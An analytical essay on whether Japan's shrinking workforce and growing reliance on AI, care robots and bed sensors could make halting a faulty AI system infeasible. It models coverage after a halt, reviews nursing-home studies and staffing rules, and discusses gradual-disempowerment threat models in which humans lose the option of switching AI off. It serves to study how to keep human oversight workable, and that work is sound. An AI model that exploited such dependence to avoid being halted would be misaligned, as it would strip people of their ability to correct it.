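# Can demographic dependence on AI make pausing or rolling it back infeasible?

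## The argument, and what stopping an AI system could mean

In several industrial countries, the working-age population (people aged 15 to 64) is shrinking while the number of old people grows. Governments there hope that artificial intelligence and robots will do some of the work that employers can no longer find staff for, above all in elder care, freight and public offices. This raises a safety question, because companies and regulators sometimes have to stop a technology after discovering a fault in it, and stopping is easy only while people can still do the work some other way. A "halt" here means any deliberate stop to the development or use of AI, from a ban on training new models to the removal of one product from one hospital.

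The argument that an ageing country could lose the option of stopping an AI system has four steps. First, the workforce shrinks. Second, AI systems take over essential work that too few people are left to do. Third, the human fallback (the people, older equipment or paper procedures that do the work when a system is off) disappears, because nobody hires and trains staff whom the service does not seem to need. Fourth, someone discovers a dangerous fault, but halting the system would leave so much work undone that no government is willing to do it, so the system stays on.

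None of these steps follows automatically from the one before. A hospital whose doctors use AI to draft discharge letters does not depend on it, because the doctors can write the letters themselves. In the sense that matters for a halt, a service depends on an AI system if it would fall below an acceptable level without that system. Every hospital in a country could adopt AI without becoming dependent on it in this sense.

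Where AI fills posts that would otherwise have stood empty, switching it off returns the service to the shortage that demography would have caused anyway. The argument is stronger where AI changes what people do in the meantime. A ministry with working robots has less reason to raise care wages, admit foreign workers or merge half-empty hospitals, and a town may keep open a service it would otherwise have closed. After ten years of this, a halt could be worse than the original shortage, because nobody took the other measures.

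### Japan's numbers and Japan's plans

Japan's working-age population peaked early, at 87.16 million in 1995, according to Hiraoka (平岡, 2024), in *【1分解説】生産年齢人口とは？*, a short explainer from the Dai-ichi Life Research Institute. The health ministry's chart of population trends, *日本の人口の推移*, shows 75.09 million in 2020 and, using the official 2023 projection, 62.13 million in 2040 and 45.35 million in 2070. The working-age population would fall by 13 million between 2020 and 2040, a little under 1% a year. Over the same period, the population aged 65 and over would grow from 36.03 million to 39.28 million, reducing the number of working-age people per older person from 2.1 to 1.6. Prefectures expect to need about 570,000 more elder care workers in 2040 than they had in 2022, according to the health ministry's *介護テクノロジーに係る施策の動向について* (2026).

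These figures depend on assumptions that policy can change. In the ministry's summary of the projection, *将来推計人口（令和５年推計）の概要*, the central case has 1.36 births per woman and a net inflow of 160,000 foreigners a year. The previous projection had more births (1.44) but a much smaller inflow (70,000). It put the working-age population in 2070 at 42.81 million, some 2.5 million fewer than the new one, probably because of the smaller inflow. The working-age population also differs from the workforce, since many Japanese people work past 65 and the government is trying to get more of them to do so. South Korea, Italy, Germany and China face declines in the same age group, at different speeds and with different immigration policies, but Japan has the most detailed plans for filling the gap with machines.

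The main plan is *ＡＩロボティクス戦略* (2026), Japan's national AI robotics strategy, which dates from March 2026 and was revised in May. In it, an interministerial conference set the goal of putting about 10 million AI robots into use in Japan by 2040, not counting driverless cars and drones, across 18 fields that include manufacturing, logistics, construction, medicine, elder care, policing and defence. The ministries say they expect such machines to increasingly supplement and replace labour over the medium and long term, and they want them to keep essential services going where the work is heavy or dangerous and staff are scarce.

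The same conference's accompanying roadmap, *各分野別のＡＩロボティクス実装ロードマップ* (2026), breaks the goal down by sector. It sets targets of 160,000 robots in small-batch manufacturing by 2030 and 2.21 million by 2040. For warehouses and delivery, the targets are 80,000 and 1.6 million. Officials calculated these figures assuming that all the necessary policy resources would be available. Until about 2030, they expect robots to patrol and move objects, which in a care home means recording data, carrying meals and tidying rooms. They expect work that needs fingers, such as pinching, kneading and assembling, to come later, because AI-controlled robots can currently manage only simple tasks, and even those with limited speed and precision.

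Japan wants its own AI model to run the machines. The developer is Noetra, a company funded by 44 large Japanese firms, with Sony, SoftBank, NEC and Honda at its core. The government project behind the model is worth one trillion yen, with 387.3 billion to be paid out in the first year, according to *Japan's National AI Infrastructure* (2026) by the market research firm IDC. Public support could reach US$6.1 billion over five years, depending on results, The Star reported in *Japan plans sovereign AI model, 10 million AI robots* (2026). The government is backing the model because it fears depending on foreign suppliers, and its ministries write that they want to keep technology and operating skill at home so that the country can cope with disasters, epidemics and geopolitical shocks. A domestic model would help if a foreign company or government cut off supply, but not much if the model itself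 were faulty. Using the same model in many of the 18 fields might even make matters worse, because one flaw could then require stopping it in all those fields at once.

A second set of targets appeared on 7 December 2026, when a government council on AI and digital reform approved an action plan for sectors short of staff. Astro Awani, in *Jepun tetapkan sasaran penggunaan AI bagi sektor hadapi kekurangan tenaga kerja*, carried the fullest list, from the Kyodo news agency:

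| Sector | Target | By |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | At least 50% of firms use AI; workload falls by the equivalent of 25,000 technical and 23,000 administrative staff | 2030 |
| Hospitals | At least 50% use AI; lighter workloads, with turnover of nurses and other professionals down 30% | 2031 |
| Elder care | Average overtime down 30% | 2031 |
| Freight | Drivers' time on loading, unloading and similar tasks down 17% from fiscal 2024 | 2030 |
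| Public transport | 10,000 autonomous vehicles in operation | fiscal 2030 |

Most of these targets aim to ease the work of people who stay in their jobs. If a care home switched off the software that had cut its overtime, the overtime would return, which would be unpleasant and expensive, but the residents would still have someone to look after them. Autonomous vehicles are different because a bus built without a driver's seat can't be handed back to a human driver. The council expressed only the construction target as an amount of human work, which is the unit needed to judge the effects of a halt.

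The same council wants to remove legal obstacles to using AI. Officials will examine more than 16,000 regulations and ordinances to see whether AI could carry out checks that now require a person to be present or to inspect something by eye, and they plan to present a review policy by March 2027, according to Jiji Press's *Japan Govt to Draw Up AI, Digital Reform Principles* (2026). The council's interim report keeps final decisions and responsibility with humans, so humans could order a halt, but that principle doesn't determine who would do the inspections afterwards.

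There are good reasons to doubt how far Japan will get. The ministries concede that the robot plans of 2015 and 2019 led to trials and early examples but spread less widely than they had hoped, partly because too few firms could install and maintain the machines and partly because demand stayed too small for mass production. AI use is still low in the sectors that matter most here. The news site 日本時事新聞, in *政府のAI戦略専門調査会、2030年の「AX」像の試案を提示* (2026), puts generative AI use at 8.9% in medicine, care and welfare and 12.4% in logistics and transport. Small firms and regions outside the big cities lack people with AI skills, as Jawa Pos noted in *Jepang Targetkan 50 Persen Perusahaan Konstruksi dan Rumah Sakit Gunakan AI* (2026), and those are often the places with the worst staff shortages. For most of Japan, then, the dependence described in the argument is a possibility for the 2030s, and a country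 that wants to keep a fallback can still do so before the old arrangements are gone.

### What a government could halt

People who call for "stopping AI" may have very different measures in mind, and the effects on a nursing home or a freight depot would vary greatly depending on the measure.

A government could impose a pause, a rollback or a withdrawal. A pause leaves the systems already in use running. The government could stop the training of new models, which would affect laboratories and data centres, or it could allow training but forbid new releases. A rollback limits a system to fewer uses or returns it to earlier software. For instance, the government could tell hospitals that a model may still draft letters but may no longer suggest drug doses, or it could order operators to go back to the previous version. A withdrawal takes a system out of use altogether, and in the extreme case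 ends a whole service, such as a town's driverless buses.

A pause switches nothing off. On the morning after it begins, every bed sensor, sorting robot and form-reading program works as it did the night before. The four-step argument therefore has little to say against a pause in the short run, and anyone who uses it in that way has confused two kinds of halt. (The drafters of a pause would have to decide whether a security repair counts as a new release. If it does, the systems in use grow less safe as the pause goes on.)

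A longer pause does cause harm, because the workforce keeps shrinking while the machines stop improving. The amount of harm depends on which tasks existing systems can already do. A pause on new models need not prevent a warehouse from buying more of the current robots, so machines could continue to take over work such as carrying and patrolling. The harm would come in tasks that current models cannot do. The order of tasks in the Japanese roadmap implies that a pause in 2027 would have little effect on meal delivery but a large effect on work needing finger dexterity, which the ministries expect machines to do after 2030.

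A rollback is less disruptive than a withdrawal, but it requires an earlier version that still works with the surrounding equipment and does not have the same fault. If all versions inherit the fault, for example from shared training data, rolling back will not fix it.

### Coverage after a halt

For a withdrawal, what matters is how much of the work still gets done. Coverage after a halt can be written as a simple ratio:

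C(t) = (h × H + R(t)) / N

Here N is the work the service needs, H is the number of staff in post, and h is each person's output without the AI system. R(t) is the reserve, meaning workers or equipment not now in use that could be brought in by time t after the switch-off. Work is measured in worker-equivalents, where one worker-equivalent is the amount that one full-time person does without the AI system. A well-practised person has h = 1. Someone who has to search for paper forms, or who has never done a night round without sensors, has a lower h.

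Suppose a service needs 100 worker-equivalents and employs 80 people, with AI making up the difference. If h is 0.9, coverage is 0.9 × 80 / 100, or 72%. A reserve of 5 would raise coverage to 77%.

Without a reserve, the service is missing 28 points for two reasons. Eight come from the lower output of the staff it has, and drills or well-kept paper procedures could recover those. The other twenty come from missing staff, which practice cannot fix, so the service must find a reserve or do less. If the law or public opinion demands 90% coverage, the service needs a reserve of 18, and with 5 it is 13 short.

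The reserve, R(t), depends on how much time has passed since the halt. It may be zero on the first night, include retired staff and workers on loan from elsewhere after a month, and include newly trained people after some years. The same R(t) can make a halt tolerable in one service and dangerous in another, because a backlog of construction paperwork can wait for the reserve to grow, while residents who need turning in bed every few hours cannot.

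Demographic change enters the calculation through H. If the staff of 80 shrinks by 1% a year, roughly the rate projected for Japan's working-age population up to 2040, and everything else stays fixed, 72 people remain after ten years. Withdrawing the AI system without a reserve would then leave 65% of the work covered, instead of 72% at the start. If ageing has also raised the work needed from 100 to 105, coverage would be 62%. A government that delays halting AI in such a service will usually find it harder to do later.

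The same numbers give a rough upper limit on the output lost during a pause. With the system on, 80 people and their machines deliver the full 100. If staff fall by 1% a year, output falls in proportion and the service buys no more machines, it delivers 99 after one year and about 90 after ten. Even then, the loss is much smaller than the loss from withdrawing the system on the first day.

The formula leaves out several things. N is partly a choice, since a hospital can postpone operations and a town hall can extend deadlines. An average of 77% may hide a city at 95% and an island at 40%, and spare nurses in Osaka cannot help on the island that same night. Reserves are also overstated when several services count the same people. If a fault in a shared model forced care homes, warehouses and hospitals to switch it off in the same week, each would call the same retired workers.

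### Impossible, or only too expensive

The claim that a country "cannot" halt an AI system has two meanings, and much of the disagreement about it arises because people switch between them.

A halt may be physically impossible for either of two reasons. First, the order may not reach the machines. The Japanese ministries plan to publish a test version of a domestic robot model as open source around June 2027. Once others have copied such a model, its developer cannot recall it, and each operator would have to stop its own copy. This is a control problem that would exist even in a country with a growing population. Second, the order may reach the machines, but nobody may be able to do their work in the time available, at any price. Dependence can cause this second problem when H and R(t) are both close to zero for a task that cannot wait.

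Far more often, a halt is probably possible but the government will not accept the consequences. At 77% coverage, the system can be switched off and most of the work still gets done. The other 23% does not, so some people wait, travel further or go without, and they will know which minister gave the order. The harm from leaving the system on may be uncertain and may fall later or on others. A government that weighs the two will halt the system only when it expects more harm from leaving it on than from the undone work. Dependence increases the harm from undone work but does not remove the choice, and an obvious and terrible danger would still justify a halt at 60% coverage. Dependence matters most for moderate faults, where the evidence is incomplete and a country with better coverage would have switched the system off as a precaution.

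This framing also shows why small reserves are worth having. In the example, five extra worker-equivalents reduce the undone work by almost a fifth, from 28 to 23. The benefit is probably greater than that, because a sensible manager assigns the first extra capacity to the most urgent tasks.

### Where the idea comes from

E. M. Forster described the physical version in his 1909 story "The Machine Stops". People live underground in single rooms, where a global Machine supplies air, food and conversation. The Machine breaks down without anyone deciding to stop it, and the people die because they have forgotten how to repair it.

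Bill Joy, co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, brought the version about choice to a wide public in 2000 with his essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us". He quoted a passage by the terrorist Theodore Kaczynski, which he had found in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. The passage describes humanity drifting into such reliance on machines that people would still have an off switch but be unable to use it, because turning the machines off "would amount to suicide".

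Two papers from 2025 developed this idea more carefully. *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that humans could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state without any sudden seizure of power, as AI replaces human labour and institutions come to need people less. *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that control erodes as a society hands more over to AI, because the society would then lose more by switching it off.

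The demographic argument differs from these because many of the missing workers in an ageing country were never born. If AI had instead outcompeted human workers, a government that switched the machines off would still have millions of people to call on, though they may be out of practice. An ageing country's machines may therefore be harder to do without, even if they are less capable.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises the gradual scenarios described by Kulveit and colleagues and by Atoosa Kasirzadeh for leaving out the ways societies push back. He objects that in both accounts each loss of human influence makes the next more likely, with no feedback in the other direction, and society slides towards catastrophe "without meaningful opposition". History, in his view, is full of groups that resisted a technology, redirected it or changed their minds about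 it. He expects the anticipation of powerful AI to provoke conflict before the technology arrives, so trends may branch or reverse.

Applied to ageing countries, the objection mainly challenges the claim that the fallback disappears. Families, nurses' unions, insurers and regulators can all see a care home losing its ability to work by hand, and any of them might insist that it keep some of that ability. A frightening accident while dependence is still slight could lead to rules requiring this. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that delegating work to AI does not by itself amount to permanent disempowerment, because people may retain the right to decide, the option of replacing the system and institutions able to revise the arrangement. On that view, disempowerment should be judged by whether these survive, since the amount of work that machines do is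 a poor guide.

I find no reason in either paper to drop the argument altogether.

Jedlička's case rests on historical analogies, which he calls mainly heuristic, and they do not show how strong the resistance would be. His list of social mechanisms includes lock-in as well as protest. There is also reason to expect less protest here than in his examples, because workers have usually fought machines that took their jobs. A robot that fills a post nobody applied for takes no one's job, and the nurse on the night shift may well be glad of the help.

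## What Japan's care robots changed in nursing homes

Nursing homes are a good place to look for early signs of dependence because Japan has subsidised care robots for more than a decade and economists have surveyed the homes that bought them. The surveys found that homes with robots had more staff than homes without, which suggests that staff could take over the work if the robots were switched off. An anthropologist who spent seven months in one home found that its care workers preferred to do without the machines. Both findings are reassuring about the feasibility of a halt, but neither covers the machines that Japan now wants to build.

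### Bed sensors, lifting aids and who pays for them

The government's term "care robot" covers simpler machines than the English words suggest. *Robots and labor in the service sector* (Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues, 2026) uses the economy ministry's definition, under which a device must sense something, make a decision and act on it. Monitoring devices, often sensors in or under the bed, tell staff that a resident has got up or fallen. Lifting aids help a care worker move someone from bed to wheelchair; the worker wears some of them, and others are free-standing. Mobility aids support residents as they walk or stand up. Communication robots talk, sing or respond to touch.

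Two ministries began subsidising the development of such devices in 2013, and from 2015 prefectures could use central government money to help homes buy them. In 2017 a prefecture typically paid half the price of a robot, up to 100,000 yen (about US$1,000), on a first-come, first-served basis. By 2019, 43 of the 47 prefectures had a scheme. According to the health ministry's August 2026 briefing, public money now covers four fifths of the cost, from a 22 billion yen budget that also helps small operators merge or share administration. Officials are concentrating the money on monitoring devices, record-keeping software and intercoms, which they say have been proven to save working time.

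The table compares the nursing homes that Eggleston and colleagues studied in 2017 with the health ministry's survey of late 2025, which covers all residential and overnight care.

| Device | Had one in 2017 | Had one in 2025 | Owners no longer using it, 2025 | Average price in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring devices | 14.9% | 47.2% | 1.8% | 254,000 yen |
| Lifting aids | 7.7% | 15.8% | 18.7% | 570,000 yen |
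| Mobility aids | about 1% | 4.4% | 11.8% | 518,000 yen |
| Communication robots | 2.8% | 2.9% | 18.8% | 394,000 yen |

The two samples differ, so the changes are only approximate, but monitoring did become more common. On the ministry's own measure, it rose from 30.0% in fiscal 2022 to 47.2% in 2025. Communication robots have hardly spread. About 90% of special nursing homes (long-stay homes for people who need constant help) now have some care technology, although that figure includes intercoms and record software.

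Since 2024, homes have also been able to earn a monthly bonus on their care fees for using technology. The lower bonus, 10 fee points, requires at least one type of device and regular data on the results. The higher one, 100 points, requires monitoring devices in every room, intercoms for all care workers, record software and evidence of improvement. In April 2026, 50.3% of special nursing homes claimed the lower bonus, up from 31.9% the previous August, but only 4.3% claimed the higher one. These payments would complicate a halt, because a home that had to switch off its sensors could lose income unless the ministry kept paying the bonus.

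### Why homes with robots had more staff

Eggleston and colleagues used a 2017 national survey with usable answers from 857 nursing homes, 26% of which had at least one robot. The average home employed 80 people, including 42 care workers and 8 nurses.

Comparing homes with and without robots would be misleading. The homes that bought robots were larger and more likely to have a personnel manager and to raise wages to keep staff, so good management might explain any advantage in staffing. Homes could also have bought robots because they were failing to find workers, which would make the robots look worse for staffing than they were. After adjusting for many such differences, the economists found that homes with robots had 7% more nurses and 4% more care workers, though the difference in care workers could be due to chance.

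To better isolate the robots' effect on staffing, the researchers looked for something that led some homes to buy robots for reasons unrelated to their staffing. They used the number of robots that each prefecture planned to subsidise in 2017, divided by its number of nursing homes. Stanford University's *How robots are easing Japan’s elder care worker shortage* calls this a "geographic nudge". A home in a generous prefecture could get a robot more easily than a similar home across the border. Economists call this an instrument. If it affects staffing only by getting homes to buy robots, any difference in staffing associated with the subsidies must come from the robots.

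The economists first estimated how strongly the subsidies influenced purchases. One extra planned robot per home raised the chance that a home owned a robot by about 43 percentage points. They then compared staffing with the adoption that the subsidies predicted. The published figures imply that one extra planned robot per home went with about 12% more care workers. Dividing 12% by 0.43 gives the estimated effect of adopting a robot, which is 28% more care workers.

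By the same method, adoption raised the number of nurses by about 39% and total staff by about 26%. All the growth came from non-regular staff, who have temporary or flexible contracts and often work part-time. The average home had about 12 non-regular care workers, and the paper concludes that adoption roughly doubled that number. Taken literally, the coefficient of 1.06 in logarithms means nearly a tripling, which would be a surprisingly large effect for a few bed sensors. Estimates for regular staff were slightly negative but indistinguishable from zero.

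Robots also seemed to help homes keep their workers. About a third of managers said that retaining staff was a problem, and adopting robots made managers 26 percentage points less likely to say so. The margin of error is wide, from about 2 to 50 points.

The survey did not record hours, so we cannot tell from the study how much work the extra people did. Eggleston and colleagues accept that if homes were hiring two part-timers in place of one full-timer, total labour may not have changed. For a halt, total labour matters more than headcount, because H in the coverage formula counts each person as working full-time.

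The instrument is also open to doubt. Prefectures that planned many robots may have helped nursing homes in other ways, and the estimate would include the effects of that help, more than doubled by the division by 0.43. The economists found similar labour markets in prefectures with and without subsidies, and they adjusted for other programmes to recruit workers or improve buildings. Still, the jump from 4% to 28% is large. They explain that homes with hiring trouble were more likely to buy robots, which would hide the benefit in a plain comparison. That is plausible, but the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size. The estimate also describes homes that a subsidy could persuade to buy a robot in 2017, and homes that buy different machines today may respond differently.

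### The same question in 2020 and 2022

Three of the same economists, Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston, later ran their own surveys, which followed homes over time and asked what the robots did. *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes* (2025) again found that employment and retention rose with robot adoption, most clearly for non-regular care workers and monitoring robots. As robots took on a larger share of particular tasks, care workers shifted their effort towards what the economists call "human touch" tasks.

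The effects were much smaller this time. In a summary for the Cato Institute, the economists report that the average home had 7.7 monitoring robots in 2020 and that doubling this number was associated with 3% more caregiving staff, or about 1.2 people. This is consistent with the earlier 28%, because buying a first robot is a different change from doubling the number of monitoring robots. The 3% is probably a better guide to what happens when a home that already uses monitoring robots adds more.

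Residents appeared to benefit too. Figures that the think tank ITIF took from the working-paper version show 26% fewer pressure ulcers (sores from lying too long in one position), 7% fewer falls at night and gains of about 2% in productivity and revenue. Staff also used restraints less. Homes that used mobility robots, however, had more falls, perhaps because frail residents were trying to move around with unfamiliar equipment. All of these are correlations. Homes that were improving for other reasons may have bought robots, and the pandemic fell between the two surveys.

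ITIF also reports a 3% fall in full-time care workers, and Lee told Engineers Ireland that robot use was associated with more demand for part-time, less experienced staff and less demand for experienced workers. A home could therefore gain staff but lose some of the knowledge of how to work without the robots, which would make a halt harder. In the coverage formula, H would rise and h, each person's output without the system, would fall, though nobody has measured the change in h.

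### What happened to Hug, Paro and Pepper

The anthropologist James Wright saw a very different side of care robots during the fieldwork for his book *Robots Won't Save Japan* (2023). He described this fieldwork in an interview with Danely in *Relatives and Robots*. He spent three months with the engineers who ran Japan's main care-robot project, then seven months in a care home he calls Sakura. There he watched staff work before the robots came, while they used three models, and after the robots had gone.

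Staff rejected Hug, a lifting robot, more firmly than either of the other robots, even though they lifted some residents eight times a day and 86% of the workers had back pain, according to Marshall (2023), in *Review of Wright, James. Robots Won’t Save Japan*. They wanted to care for people with their own hands, and one felt that the machine moved residents "like a piece of luggage".

Workers had to clean, store, update and move Paro, a furry robot seal that responds to touch and sound, and Pepper, a humanoid that talks and gestures, which left them less time for residents. In Marshall's summary, staff found the robots more trouble than they were worth, and residents got little out of them unless a worker joined in. The engineers Wright studied seldom dealt with the people who would use their machines, which helps explain why the robots suited nursing homes poorly.

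The workers at Sakura did not object to technology in general. They kept their records on iPads, and the home later acquired robot vacuum cleaners, which did a job that nobody wanted. In a review, *Can 'Robots Won't Save Japan' Save Robotics?*, Hundt (2024) argues that Wright's own descriptions of the residents suggest the robot seal Paro did better than Wright and the care team believed.

### How both accounts can be right

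Most of the disagreement goes away once the devices are separated. Wright studied one lifting robot and two communication robots. The economists found their clearest effects for monitoring devices, which Sakura did not test. In the ministry's 2025 survey, nearly a fifth of the services that had acquired lifting aids or communication robots no longer used them, so Sakura's experience was fairly common. Fewer than one in fifty had given up monitoring. (The survey deliberately included extra homes that claim technology bonuses, and they have a financial reason to keep their sensors on, but that is unlikely to explain a tenfold difference.)

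The same survey suggests why. Among services with lifting aids, 84% reported less strain on staff, but only 39% reported more efficient work. For monitoring devices, the figures were 78% and 67%. A lifting aid may protect a worker's back but take longer than two strong colleagues lifting by hand. With a bed sensor, staff don't have to walk down the corridor to check on a resident who is asleep.

Managers also reported more benefit from the robots than workers did. When Eggleston and colleagues surveyed more than 700 managers in 2020, 72% agreed that monitoring robots relieved workers' mental stress. In a government survey they cite, only 42% of workers who had used such robots said the same. The surveys differed in other ways, but managers who chose and paid for a robot may well think better of it than the workers who have to use it.

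A larger staff does not by itself prove that robots save labour. If the machines create extra tasks, a home might hire more part-timers to do them, and Wright's hidden work would appear in the economists' data as job growth. Eggleston and colleagues found no increase in revenue to match the extra staff, which is consistent with either extra tasks or better care. The lower turnover is evidence against extra tasks, because people seldom stay longer in a job that has become more irritating. Without data on hours, it remains unclear whether the robots save labour.

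Neither Wright nor the economists found a nursing home where robots had taken over the work of missing staff on any scale. The shortage that justified the subsidies continues. In a 2025 survey by the Welfare and Medical Service Agency (2026), a public lender to care homes, 64.0% of 935 special nursing homes said they were short of staff. That share was down from 69.0% a year earlier, but the homes that were short now lacked 5.5 people on average, up from 3.6.

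### Taking the robots away

If Japan's communication robots developed a dangerous fault, nursing homes could put them away, as many already have. Without lifting aids, more workers would strain their backs and some might resign, but workers at most homes still lift residents by hand every day.

Monitoring devices would be harder to withdraw because they have changed how homes work at night. Of the 2,705 services using them in the ministry's survey, 40% had replaced fixed rounds with visits based on each resident's condition, and 36% made fewer rounds. Only 3.3% had reduced night staff. If the sensors were switched off, nearly all of these homes would still have as many night staff as before they adopted them, but those staff would have to resume any rounds they had dropped.

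Staff might not manage well at first without the sensors. In 20% of the services, they no longer made regular rounds even for residents who needed checking at night, and went to individual rooms when a sensor alerted them. A worker hired since then may not know how often to check each resident or which residents are likely to fall. But only 33% of services had enough devices to monitor every resident, so staff in most of the others still got some practice at working without them. A home can also practise by turning off the sensors on one corridor for one night.

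The longer-term loss depends on how much robots help a home attract and keep workers. Suppose a home with robots has exactly the staff it needs, and everyone it gained through the robots leaves after they are withdrawn. The home would lose about 3% of its caregivers based on the 2020 and 2022 figures for a doubling of sensors, or about 22% based on the 2017 estimate (100 / 1.28 = 78). These losses would build up over months as people resigned, which would give managers time to respond. Even a 22% loss would only return the home to the staffing of comparable homes without robots. Those homes made up three quarters of the 2017 sample and were open and nearly full, though their residents had slightly lighter needs.

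That comparison fails if a home has used its robots to take in more residents. The later surveys linked monitoring and lifting robots to a larger number of residents. A home that has grown this way has more work to cover (N in the formula), so it cannot go back to its old staffing without moving people out.

On present evidence, nearly all of Japan's care robots add to staff rather than replace them, so nursing homes could remove them safely, though with some discomfort. If a device has replaced staff, a home can't safely remove it until someone else is ready to do the work. The same sensor can have either role, depending on whether the home keeps the night worker whose rounds it has shortened.

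### AIREC and the machines after 2030

Waseda University is developing AIREC, a 150-kilogram humanoid robot meant to do a care worker's physical tasks, with government funding. BusinessWorld's *AI robots may hold key to nursing Japan’s aging population*, a Reuters report from early 2025, describes a demonstration in which AIREC put one hand on a man's knee and the other on his shoulder and rolled him onto his side, as care workers do to change a nappy or prevent bedsores. AIREC can also help someone sit up, put on socks, fold laundry and cook scrambled eggs.

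Shigeki Sugano, who leads the project, does not expect the robot to be ready for nursing homes until around 2030, and says it will initially cost at least 10 million yen (US$67,000). He says robots that touch people need far more precision and intelligence than robots that do chores. Such forecasts have a poor record in Japan, where the government in 2007 envisioned robots as part of daily life by 2025. The national robot plan includes 700,000 AI robots for the care sector by 2040, with lifting, turning, bathing and toileting among the later tasks.

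At 10 million yen, AIREC would cost about 40 times as much as a monitoring device. A home can justify buying a sensor because it makes the night shift easier, but it would probably want a robot at AIREC's price to save wages. Care workers earned an average of 965 yen an hour in 2017, so 10 million yen would have paid for about 10,400 hours of work, or five years of one full-time job. A robot that replaced one full-time worker for longer than that would pay for itself, leaving aside repairs and electricity.

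Care robots would be harder to pause if they replaced staff. If a nursing home replaced one of its two night workers with a robot that did the same work, switching the robot off would halve coverage and leave the other worker alone with every resident who needed two people to lift.

The health ministry says it wants homes to spend the time they save on direct care, shorter hours and training. If they do, even very capable robots would not reduce the number of staff. But the government also says care work must become at least 20% more efficient by 2040. Suppose that means homes provide the same care with a fifth less labour and employ a fifth fewer people. If the technology were then withdrawn, the remaining staff could do only 80% of the work, even if they all remembered perfectly how to do it by hand. The law limits such cuts by setting a minimum number of staff for each resident, but the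 ministry has begun to relax the minimum for some homes that use sensors.

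## Japan's staffing rules that let sensors stand in for staff

Japanese law now lets some nursing homes employ fewer people if they have bed sensors. A fully staffed home can switch its sensors off and carry on, but a home that relies on this rule would then have fewer staff per resident than the law requires (the minimum staffing ratio). It would be breaking the law even if its staff could look after residents well without the sensors.

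### The 2024 exception

A home must ordinarily employ one care worker or nurse for every three residents who need care, counting part-timers as fractions of a full-time post. Since 2024, some homes may employ 0.9 for every three residents instead. The exception covers "specified facilities", which are mainly private retirement homes and serviced flats licensed to provide care. It does not cover special nursing homes or geriatric health facilities, where older people receive rehabilitation before going home.

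The health ministry explained the conditions to a government working group on deregulation in *特定施設等における人員配置基準の特例的な柔軟化等について* (2025). The home needs the same equipment as for the higher technology bonus: a monitoring device in every room, intercoms for all care workers and record software. (Residents may ask for their own sensor to be switched off.) It must also divide up the work sensibly, for example by giving cleaning and bed-making to assistants. A committee that includes the people who provide the care has to plan five safeguards:

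- adequate breaks and decent working conditions for staff
- emergency cover, mainly from staff who live nearby and can come in at short notice
- regular checks for equipment faults, carried out with the manufacturer
- training for staff
- individual visits to residents who need someone to come to their room

The home then tries the new way of working for at least three months while still meeting the ordinary staffing rule. It must show that care workers spend a larger share of their time on direct care, that total hours and overtime have fallen, and that neither residents' wellbeing nor workers' stress has got worse. It repeats these checks at least once a year. According to a summary of the rule published by Toyonaka city, the home may not cut staffing below the level it reported after the trial unless it runs a new trial.

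The emergency cover and the fault checks would both help if the sensors failed one night. But all the tests measure how the home runs with its technology on, so none requires staff to show they can work without it.

The ministry has also relaxed the rules for night shifts, for special nursing homes in 2021 and for most geriatric health facilities in 2024. In the health facilities, the minimum fell from two night workers to 1.6, with at least one on duty at all times, so in effect the second worker can be absent for two fifths of the night. To qualify, a facility must have a sensor for every resident and an intercom for every night worker, and it must complete a similar three-month trial. If it lost the sensors, it would need the second worker for the whole night again, starting that evening.

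### If the sensors are recalled

A private home with 60 residents needs 20 full-time workers under the ordinary rule and 18 under the exception. If the manufacturer recalls the sensors, the home no longer qualifies for the exception and must find two more workers or reduce its residents to 54.

Two workers, each working 40 hours a week, cover 80 of the week's 168 hours, so they add less than half a person on average to the number on duty. Staff who live nearby could probably fill that gap for a few days. But a recall can last for months, and every home with the same model of sensor would be looking for staff at the same time. Care workers are already hard to hire. In June 2026 there were 3.76 care vacancies for every applicant, compared with 1.01 across all occupations, according to the health ministry's *介護人材確保に向けた処遇改善等* (2026). In Tokyo there were 8.12 care vacancies for every applicant.

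The ministry could let these homes continue with 18 workers during a halt, since the exception is a ministerial ordinance that it can amend. The summaries of the rule mention no grace period, but officials could create one quickly. They would then have to take responsibility for the change and explain to families why 18 workers were enough without sensors, when the ministry had previously allowed that number only because of the sensors.

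Most homes would not face this problem. In a 2023 survey, specified facilities averaged 2.6 residents per worker, or about 23 workers for a 60-resident home. A home with that many staff would still meet the ordinary rule without any sensors.

### What the government trials found

In fiscal 2024 the ministry ran trials in ten homes that used the exception or worked in a similar way. The number of residents per worker rose in nine of them, with the largest increase from 2.60 to 3.14. In the tenth home, it fell from 2.50 to 2.47. Four homes ended with more than three residents per worker, but none reached the exception's limit of 3.33.

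Three of the ten homes had already taken part the year before. In these homes, direct care rose from 209.3 to 232.3 minutes per eight-hour shift, which the ministry counts as a success, but slack fell from 36.6 to 22.9 minutes. The ministry defines slack as working time in which staff are free to deal with something unexpected, so staff would draw on it first if the sensors were switched off.

In the 60-resident home, 18 people doing the work of 20 would each have to work the equivalent of an extra 53 minutes per shift. Slack of 36.6 minutes would cover only about 70% of that, and 22.9 minutes only 43%. Residents benefit from the extra care on ordinary days, but the home has less room to cope when something goes wrong.

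The only special nursing home in the trials lost staff during the study through resignations, leave and influenza. Its workers reported that they had maintained the same level of care, and they credited the technology. A home can become dependent on the technology without anyone deciding to cut a post, if the manager finds that shifts still work with fewer staff and stops advertising the vacancy.

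These trials were small, and they compared each home only with its own past. Staff recorded their own working time and judged whether residents had become more expressive. The health ministry's August 2026 briefing reports a larger set of results. In 42 homes with a sensor for every bed, studied between fiscal 2020 and 2025, the number of residents each worker could look after at night rose by 38%. A home that used all of that gain to cut night staff would keep about 72 of every 100 workers. If the sensors were then turned off, those workers could cover only about 72% of the work.

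### Few homes have used the exception

By the end of November 2025, only nine homes, run by three operators, were using the exception. The ministry's count had reached 27 by mid-January 2026, although some of the increase may reflect late reports from local authorities. That is less than 0.5% of the more than 6,000 specified facilities. If all 27 homes had 60 residents and used the exception in full, they would operate with 54 fewer workers in total.

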